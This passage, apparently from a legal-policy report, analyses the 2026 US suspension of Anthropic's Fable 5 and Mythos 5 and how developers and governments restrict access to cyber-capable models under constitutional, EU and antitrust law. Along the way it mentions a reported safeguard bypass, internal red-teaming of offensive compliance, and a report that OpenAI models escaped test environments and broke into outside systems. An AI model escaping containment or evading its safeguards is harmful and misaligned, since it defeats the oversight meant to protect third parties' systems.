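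The third premise is easier to accept for a chatbot's answer than for an agent's actions. An explanation of how a firewall works is text for a person to read, but a sequence of commands that breaks into somebody else's network is conduct, even though it is also text. It is also unclear who is speaking when a model answers, because the developer chose the training methods and the user chose the prompt, but neither chose the words of the answer. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

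The right to receive information has firmer support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The American readers won without anyone relying on the foreign publishers' rights. Similarly, an American user needs to show only that a model's answers are the kind of information the First Amendment covers, not that the model itself has rights.

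Even if a court accepted all of this and held that the First Amendment applies, the government could still win. The outcome would depend on how strictly the court examined the restriction.

### How strictly a court would examine the restriction

| Standard | What the government must show | Who would argue for it | Likely result for the June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it | The government, which would call access a commercial service | The letter survives |
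| Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, with no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | The government as a fallback, because it is regulating what a model does | Uncertain, since the letter covered every answer |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and the least restrictive effective means | Users and developers, who would say that officials object to what the model tells people | The letter probably fails |
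| Rule against prior restraint | For a ban on publishing, roughly, grave harm that is direct and almost certain | A developer forbidden to publish weights | A similar ban on publication would very probably fail without stronger evidence |

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume it invalid. In a rare exception, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had put together largely from public sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. Publishing an AI model's weights raises the same concern that a mistaken decision to allow publication could do far more harm than a mistaken delay.

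But the precedent is weak. No appeals court ruled on it, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The government had also gone to a judge, under a statute that expressly covered nuclear secrets, and filed detailed evidence. Lutnick did none of this before sending his letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the suspected bypass as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and says that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. A court that used either of the two strictest standards would have to determine who was right.

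The government would prefer to rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, accepted the aim of keeping data on 170 million American users from China, and deferred to Congress's predictions about a security threat. A court would probably show some of the same deference to a finding that foreign intelligence services could use Mythos 5. But Congress passed the TikTok law after long study and gave the company 270 days to sell. The law also concerned foreign control of an app rather than foreign customers of an American one.

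These standards can favor a broad order over a narrow one. Lutnick's letter restricted every answer, whatever its subject, so the government could call it content-neutral and ask for intermediate scrutiny. An order that blocked only answers about breaking into networks would burden far less speech, but it would single out a subject and so invite strict scrutiny. The narrower order might still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful skills, such as how to petition the UN. A ban on teaching a foreign intelligence service to attack a hospital would be much easier to defend.

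Officials can also influence what a model tells its users by bargaining with the developer. According to *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a speechmap blog post drafted with Fable 5's help, the model returned on 1 July with new safety filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed in private talks. The post calls this a prior restraint because there was no published standard for the filters and no procedure for challenging them. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech on their behalf. An agreement reached while an export ban is in force does not look fully voluntary, but Anthropic has not complained of coercion. A user would also have trouble proving that the government, rather than the company, blocked a given answer.

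Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, suggests a different claim for a developer, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she rejected. Özden was writing about the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. The argument helps a developer more when the government orders it to change what its model will do than when the government orders it to close accounts, since closing an account forces nobody to express anything.

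### The rulings of August and September 2026

That Pentagon dispute led to the two most relevant court decisions since June, though neither concerns public access to a model. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and four other organisations, including the Cato Institute, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

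On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures before her. She found that officials had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she accepted that security decisions deserve deference, but found that the officials' own words showed they wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had raised no concern about the model's safety when he met the company in February.

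In a case about the other statute, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, on speech, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the statute at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds in restrictions. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

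Under Lin's reasoning, a developer in a dispute over access need not prove that weights or outputs are speech if it can show that officials denied it a licence because it had criticised them. That motive is hard to prove unless officials reveal it. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, but Hegseth did not write it, and Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of diversion.

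### Notice, evidence and a chance to reply

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applies this to national security. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should first have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it. The company had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not judge whether Obama was right that the purchase threatened national security.

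Anthropic would first need to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Ralls could show this because it already owned its projects. The government would answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, as the Supreme Court held in 1904, and that Anthropic itself chose to cut off Americans. The company could point to its existing contracts and argue that cutting off Americans was a predictable effect of an order it could not obey by cutting off only foreigners.

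Accounts of the day leave it unclear whether the procedure was adequate. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a security threat without giving details, and told the company to withdraw the models or face licensing. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's report that chief executive Dario Amodei then had three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., so the 90 minutes seem to have been an ultimatum before the letter rather than a deadline for obeying it.

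| Required by *Ralls* | What Anthropic received on 12 June |
|---|---|
| Notice of the action | A warning by telephone a few hours earlier, then the letter |
| Unclassified evidence | An oral description of one suspected bypass; the letter gave no specifics, according to the company |
| A chance to rebut it | Three calls, before the company had seen any written evidence |

The government's best answer is that it had to act urgently. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors seize 47 barrels of supposedly rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the export lawyer's version of this argument, that the government should stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. The September ruling also helps the government, because the judges rejected Anthropic's due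 process claim on the grounds that the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it.

A court might therefore have excused the lack of a hearing on 12 June. It would have been less ready to excuse a continued lack of written reasons a week later, when Anthropic had stopped serving the models and the emergency had largely passed. If the government shared its evidence during the talks that followed, its position would be much stronger.

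Customers have a weaker claim than developers. Legion, the San Jose company that sued in June, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. But in 1980 the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before officials ended the home's funding, because their loss resulted only indirectly from action against the home. Legion was in much the same position as the residents, though it dropped its suit before any ruling.

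A classified threshold would create a different problem if officials used it to refuse licences to models that score too high. If the test, the score and the limit were all secret, a developer's right to see unclassified evidence would be useless, and the developer couldn't tell how to bring its next model below the limit. The secret testing under Trump's June executive order doesn't deprive a developer of anything as long as it is voluntary.

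The government can keep a test secret and still give the developer a summary of the results. In 2012 the federal appeals court for California held that, when the Treasury freezes a group's assets on classified evidence, it must consider giving the group an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. For an AI model, the summary could state that the model completed a network attack unaided in seven of ten trials, against a limit of three. The individual tasks could stay secret, which would also stop developers from training their models to fail them. In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was glad the Court had not relied on evidence the company could not see.

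### Foreign employees and foreigners abroad

A foreigner's constitutional rights depend heavily on where she is. A British engineer in San Francisco has rights to due process and equal protection. But courts are lenient when the federal government treats foreigners differently from citizens, because it is responsible for immigration and foreign affairs. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that kept most foreigners out of the civil service, but the agency that made the rule had no responsibility for foreign policy, and the Court suggested that the president might have been able to impose it. The Commerce Department, by contrast, is responsible for export controls, so the engineer would probably lose a claim based on nationality alone.

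She could more plausibly argue that a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence made little sense for someone already working for the company that built the model. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff might exclude researchers the company needed to fix the flaw that worried officials.

An employer that restricts access too broadly can itself break the law. The regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, as the Harvard Law Review explains, so an Indian citizen with a green card could have kept her access. American law also forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship against refugees and most permanent residents unless another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

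American colleagues may have rights of their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute represents researchers in a suit against a visa policy, and argues that the policy interferes with American researchers' right to hear from noncitizen colleagues. An American engineer could make a similar claim if she were no longer allowed to discuss a model with a British colleague. The claim would be hard to win, because in 1972 the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited, as long as it gave a legitimate and honest reason.

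A nurse in Toronto has almost no protection under the American Constitution. In 2020 the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American speaker who wants to reach her is still protected. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the federal appeals court for California struck down rules that let officials consider a documentary's message when deciding whether it qualified for export benefits. Anthropic could therefore rely on its own right to communicate with her, if a court regarded a model's answers as the company's speech. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, could try a similar argument about communicating with its own team.

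### A European ban on users outside the Union

Article 52 of the EU Charter sets one general test for limits on rights. Suppose a French company hosts a model that can attack a network unaided, and a new EU regulation forbids the company to serve anyone outside the Union. The ban would have to pass this test because it limits the company's freedom to conduct a business and its freedom to impart information, which the Charter protects across borders. Under *Kadi*, a foreigner affected by an EU measure can also invoke fundamental rights, but a customer in Toronto would have to prove that the ban concerned her directly enough to sue.

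The limit must be provided for by law, clearly enough for people to foresee how it applies to them. A published regulation that names the capability and defines who counts as outside the Union would meet this requirement, but a private letter to one company about "dangerous models" probably would not.

Article 52 also protects the essence, or core, of each right. The ban probably leaves that core intact, because it covers only one model and the company can still sell others and publish its research.

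Protecting hospitals and power grids from attack easily qualifies as a legitimate aim. The EU could not use security to justify protecting European companies from foreign competitors, which would be a different aim.

The ban must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would be about equally effective. The ban would stop some attackers, but not those who live in the EU or disguise their location. The company would propose identity checks, filters and monitoring as milder alternatives.

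**Proportionality.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has 100,000 customers outside the EU and 50 of them would use it for attacks. Checks would stop 45 of the attackers and turn away 2,000 honest customers who cannot prove who they are. The ban would stop all 50 attackers and turn away all 99,950 honest customers. Since the checks would let five attackers through, the EU could argue that they are less effective and the ban is therefore necessary. It would still have to justify turning away another 97,950 honest customers to stop those five. That argument might succeed if each of the five could shut down a power grid, but it would fail if they could only deface websites.

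The length of a ban could decide a close case. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a broadcasting ban imposed on the Russian state channel RT France after the invasion of Ukraine. The ban was temporary, the channel could still do other work such as interviews, and the court accepted that urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing. A month's ban on the French model while testers examined it would probably survive too, but a permanent ban against every country outside the EU probably would not unless the evidence of danger was very strong.

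### Writing a denial that can survive in court

A government that expects to defend a denial in court should first obtain a statute that specifies the power and the kind of capability it covers. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Judges would also give more weight to Congress's findings than to an official's letter, as they did in the TikTok case.

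Officials should set the criteria for restricting a model before it is built. The commentator Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), objected that the June order was based on no formal testing or agreed threshold. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also criticised the selective use of export controls against a company the administration disliked. If officials publish a threshold and apply it to every model that crosses it, they can much more easily explain why they restricted one company and not its competitor, and a developer will find it much harder to prove retaliation.

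The order should be no broader than necessary. It could block only answers that assist network attacks, restrict named end users instead of all foreigners, and let foreign staff keep working under supervision. Officials should record why they rejected each milder option. The procurement statute that the Washington court applied in September has a similar requirement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth had to address whether less intrusive measures were reasonably available. A written finding gives judges something to review, though it helps the government only if it is true.

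In an emergency, officials could impose a freeze of, say, three days, but would then have to provide written reasons, the unclassified evidence and a hearing before someone who did not make the decision. The restriction would lapse after a month unless the government renewed it on fresh evidence. A freeze on model weights has to come before publication, when it is most useful but American courts are most suspicious of it. The government should therefore go to a judge within days and carry the burden of proof, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965.

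## Withholding decided by developers

Developers made many of the access decisions of 2026 themselves, starting with Anthropic's in April. A developer can usually turn a customer away without defending the decision in court, because it is selling its own service and may choose its buyers, but a government that cuts off the same customer may have to justify itself to a judge.

A treaty doesn't bind a developer until domestic law carries it out, and American law by default lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may decide with whom it deals if it has no purpose of creating a monopoly. There are limits: a customer can sue over a broken contract, companies may not refuse a contract because of race, and competition law restricts when powerful companies or groups of companies can refuse to deal. A hospital that is merely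 left off a developer's list of partners with access to a model has no contract or race discrimination claim, and probably no competition claim.

Canada could not normally complain to Washington either, since a state doesn't answer for a company just because the company is based there.

### When a company's refusal counts as a state's

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility list the exceptions, and three of them could apply to an AI developer:

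- **Public authority.** The law gives the company a governmental power and the company is using it, as when a private firm runs a prison.
- **Instruction or control.** The company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts apply this strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it controlled those particular operations.
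- **Later adoption.** The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the same court held that Ayatollah Khomeini's decision to prolong the occupation turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Mere approval is not enough.

Attribution establishes only whether a refusal was the act of a state or of the developer. The excluded state must still identify a duty that the refusal breached. Officials' own conduct is always attributable to their state, so their request to a developer is an act of that state even if the developer's response is not.

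Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners in April as a commercial decision, without a statute or an order. The White House opposed a plan to give 120 companies access, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power and described its talks with the government as collaborative, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later it announced about 150 new partners. Officials evidently had influence but not control, and Anthropic itself decided to exclude everyone else.

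OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) suggests that US officials only asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 in June. If so, the decisions to refuse customers access were probably still OpenAI's. But The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. If that is right, officials controlled each refusal, and a customer they rejected could attribute the refusal to the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release on 9 July came only after the administration had approved it. OpenAI also had reason to take a request seriously, because Lutnick had shut down its competitor two weeks earlier.

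Trade law may set a lower bar for treating companies' decisions to withhold as a government restriction. In 1988 a GATT panel examined Japan's informal guidance to its chipmakers not to export below cost. The guidance was not legally binding, but the panel treated it as an export restriction because the companies had strong reasons to comply and the system depended on government action. That ruling concerned goods, so it would apply more readily to model weights than to a hosted model.

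OpenAI also gave the government a list of its partners. If officials only read the list, they neither controlled nor adopted it. Annex A, by contrast, was part of Lutnick's own letter. A cabinet member himself excluded everyone not on it, so no rule of attribution is needed to treat the exclusion as the government's act. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions on Annex A, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American.

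Trump's June order lets developers choose trusted partners together with officials, but any company may choose its customers, so this is not a governmental power. Choosing who gets access would become one if Congress made it a crime to use certain models without a certificate and let developers issue the certificates.

### Anthropic's lists and tiers

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US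 order* reports that some early partners kept Mythos Preview even after Lutnick's order shut down Mythos 5.

In August Anthropic started offering a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. A hospital can now scan its code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but it cannot ask the model for an attack. This gives many hospitals most of what they wanted, but security companies that test their clients' defences by breaking in need more.

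They can apply to the Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which since October has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
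| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

A small testing firm can qualify for the middle tier if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also use secure logins and run background checks. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

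A rejected applicant keeps access to the public models and may apply again after seven days. Anthropic mentions no appeal process, and it reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government but doesn't explain who makes the final decision. Whether a refusal is legally the government's decision or Anthropic's depends on whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

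By late November the newest model in the programme was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but Fable's safeguards block or limit risky work. Anthropic therefore lets anyone with an account use the model but withholds some of its functions.

### OpenAI's tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI preferred verifying users to limiting access to a short list. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which users unlock stronger capabilities by proving more about themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's first stated principle was to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks.

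Since August the programme has had two tiers: Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits (working methods of attack). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models comply with requests for advanced offensive techniques. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure compliance more than skill. Still, an applicant admitted to Blue but refused Red gains almost nothing for this kind of work.

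In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that rating means the model can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model widely but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Under its current rules, published on its help pages, OpenAI loosens Astra's safeguards only inside organisations with Red approval. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, requires a further approval. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks.

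Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue, while Red is for organisations. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A hospital that only wants to protect itself might do badly on the last factor. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission. Approved users can ask support staff about harmless requests that the safeguards blocked, but OpenAI describes no appeal for rejected applicants. OpenAI says the programme has "thousands" of participants, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

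### The RUSI criticism

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, accepts that developers have good reasons to sort their users into tiers but objects to how they do it. She asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone "on the wrong side of the line" can do about it.

She wrote while the June controls were still in force, and later changes have addressed only part of her criticism. Anthropic's October rules largely answer her complaint about criteria, since a testing firm can now check most of the requirements before it applies. OpenAI's factors are much vaguer. Neither company has done much to improve recourse. Applying again helps a firm that forgot a certificate, but does little for one whose reviewer misunderstood its work, because the same company judges the second application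 by the same standards.

Hurel also worries that, without common standards, each developer negotiates alone with a government that can hurt it, and may accept terms that the industry as a whole would have resisted. She contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's order with the EU's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to evaluate a model, but on a published legal basis. Since formal standards take years, she suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules, a shared vocabulary of access levels, and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner.

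Developers know their models, which is the best argument for leaving these decisions to them. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and few governments could repeat that before a release. Developers also see how customers use a model and can close an account or tighten a filter the same day. They can also restrict a model more precisely than officials can. Lutnick's letter cut off all access for foreign users, while Anthropic found a way to give a hospital the patch without the means of attack.

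A developer that knows its model well may still know little about applicants such as a hospital in Nairobi or a foreign intelligence service. It also earns money from admitting customers, and it may gain prestige from describing a product as too dangerous to sell. Its knowledge of the model is also incomplete. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's own models escaped from test environments during the summer and broke into outside systems. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue are too strict and leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them make the first decision on each applicant, but it doesn't justify making them the only ones who can correct that decision.

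### One company refuses, or several agree to

Common standards like those Hurel wants could put developers in conflict with competition law, which treats a joint refusal far more severely than a refusal by one company.

In the United States, a company acting alone can violate antitrust law by refusing to deal only if it has, or is close to having, monopoly power, and even a monopolist has no general duty to help its rivals. The best-known exception involved a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. It ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell him lift tickets even at the retail price, which made sense mainly as a way to drive him out of business. In the EU, a dominant company traditionally has to supply a rival only if its product is indispensable, refusing would eliminate competition, and it has no objective justification for refusing.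 In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms that a company has opened to outside developers, but accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is obviously dominant. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much output. Anthropic would be most open to challenge if it refused Mythos to a company that makes security scanners while running its own scanner on it. So far it has instead invited such companies to build Mythos into their products. It does not yet let them sell products whose users can prompt the model freely, but it has a plausible security reason for that.

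A joint refusal to supply is illegal much more often than a refusal by one company. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of dress designers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the copying might itself have been unlawful. In 1978 the Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because companies may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. American judges now weigh some joint refusals case by case, particularly if the participants lack market power, but the leading AI developers together would have substantial market power.

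Suppose Anthropic closes an account that a customer used for ransomware and warns OpenAI. Both companies are probably safe under antitrust law if OpenAI checks the warning and makes its own decision, but they have formed a boycott if each has promised to reject any customer the other rejects. Nuclear supplier states consult one another before approving an export that another has refused, but companies that copied this practice would run a serious antitrust risk.

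Informal approval from officials would not protect developers from antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to withhold a capability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of their scheme to support prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval from officials does not give immunity from the law.

### Making joint withholding lawful

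The simplest solution is to remove the need for companies to agree with one another. A treaty could oblige its parties to prohibit the supply of a certain capability to unverified users. If each party then passes a law that binds every developer separately, developers can comply without making any agreement with their competitors.

Developers may still need to cooperate, for example to keep a common register of users caught attacking networks. In the United States they would want a statute that expressly exempts the arrangement from antitrust law, because courts are reluctant to infer exemptions. Congress already has a model in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the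 purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years. The government used the procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The procedure might also cover AI models, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, but nobody has tested that.

EU competition law already exempts restrictive agreements between companies if they improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave real competition. In 1999 the European Commission relied on this exemption to let manufacturers agree to stop making the least efficient washing machines. Developers could argue that withholding attack tools from unverified users likewise benefits everyone, but they would have to assess the conditions themselves and pay the fine if they were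 wrong. To be protected by statute, they would need an EU regulation, not just a law in one member state. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that national authorities must disregard a national law that requires companies to break the EU's competition rules.

Whichever form it takes, the text should name the capability and the users it excludes, put a public authority in charge, and set an expiry date. Developers should share evidence of misuse but never prices or sales plans. Customers on the common register also need a way to get off it, because a mistaken entry would shut them out of every leading model.

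### Three ways to divide the decision

An international agreement could leave decisions about withholding to developers, require states to set a minimum, or require a state's approval. The sample wording is invented.

| Design | Sample wording | Who is responsible for a wrongful refusal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide | "Nothing in this agreement limits a developer's choice of customers." | The developer, under domestic law | One careless developer sells to attackers |
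| States set minimum standards | "Each party shall require developers to verify users of the capabilities in Annex 1." | The developer, if it was stricter than the law required | The minimum is too low or out of date |
| States approve access | "No developer shall give access without the approval of its national authority." | The state | Delay, and refusals for political reasons |

Leaving withholding decisions to developers is roughly the current arrangement, apart from export controls and informal pressure. It draws on developers' knowledge and lets them act quickly. But when developers set different standards, an attacker refused by one can try another, just as a defender can.

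State approval closes that gap and makes somebody publicly answerable. Trade rules and constitutional rights limit what officials may refuse, but not what a company refuses on its own. However, state approval takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on an ordinary cyber defender's request for access in two days, but sets no target for the tier it reviews with the government. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release. OpenAI went along with that process but objected to making it permanent, saying it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI has an interest in selling sooner, but the delay does hurt defenders. Officials could shorten it by approving each model once and letting the developer decide which customers get access.

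Minimum standards are the better default for hosted models. A state would be in breach if it let a developer skip the checks, but developers could still adapt their safeguards faster than any regulator could. Developers also wouldn't have to agree on standards among themselves. However, minimum standards don't prevent excessive caution. A developer could verify the hospital in Toronto, find nothing wrong, and still refuse it because it thinks small customers aren't worth the effort.

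Drafters who want to help the hospital would have to add duties that developers owe to applicants. They could require developers to publish their criteria, give rejected applicants short written reasons, and have each rejection reviewed within, say, two weeks by someone who did not make the original decision. Attackers could use the reasons to pass the next check, so a developer should be able to omit details that would reveal its detection methods. The hospital would still have no claim to access, but it would know what to change, and a reviewer could correct a plain mistake.
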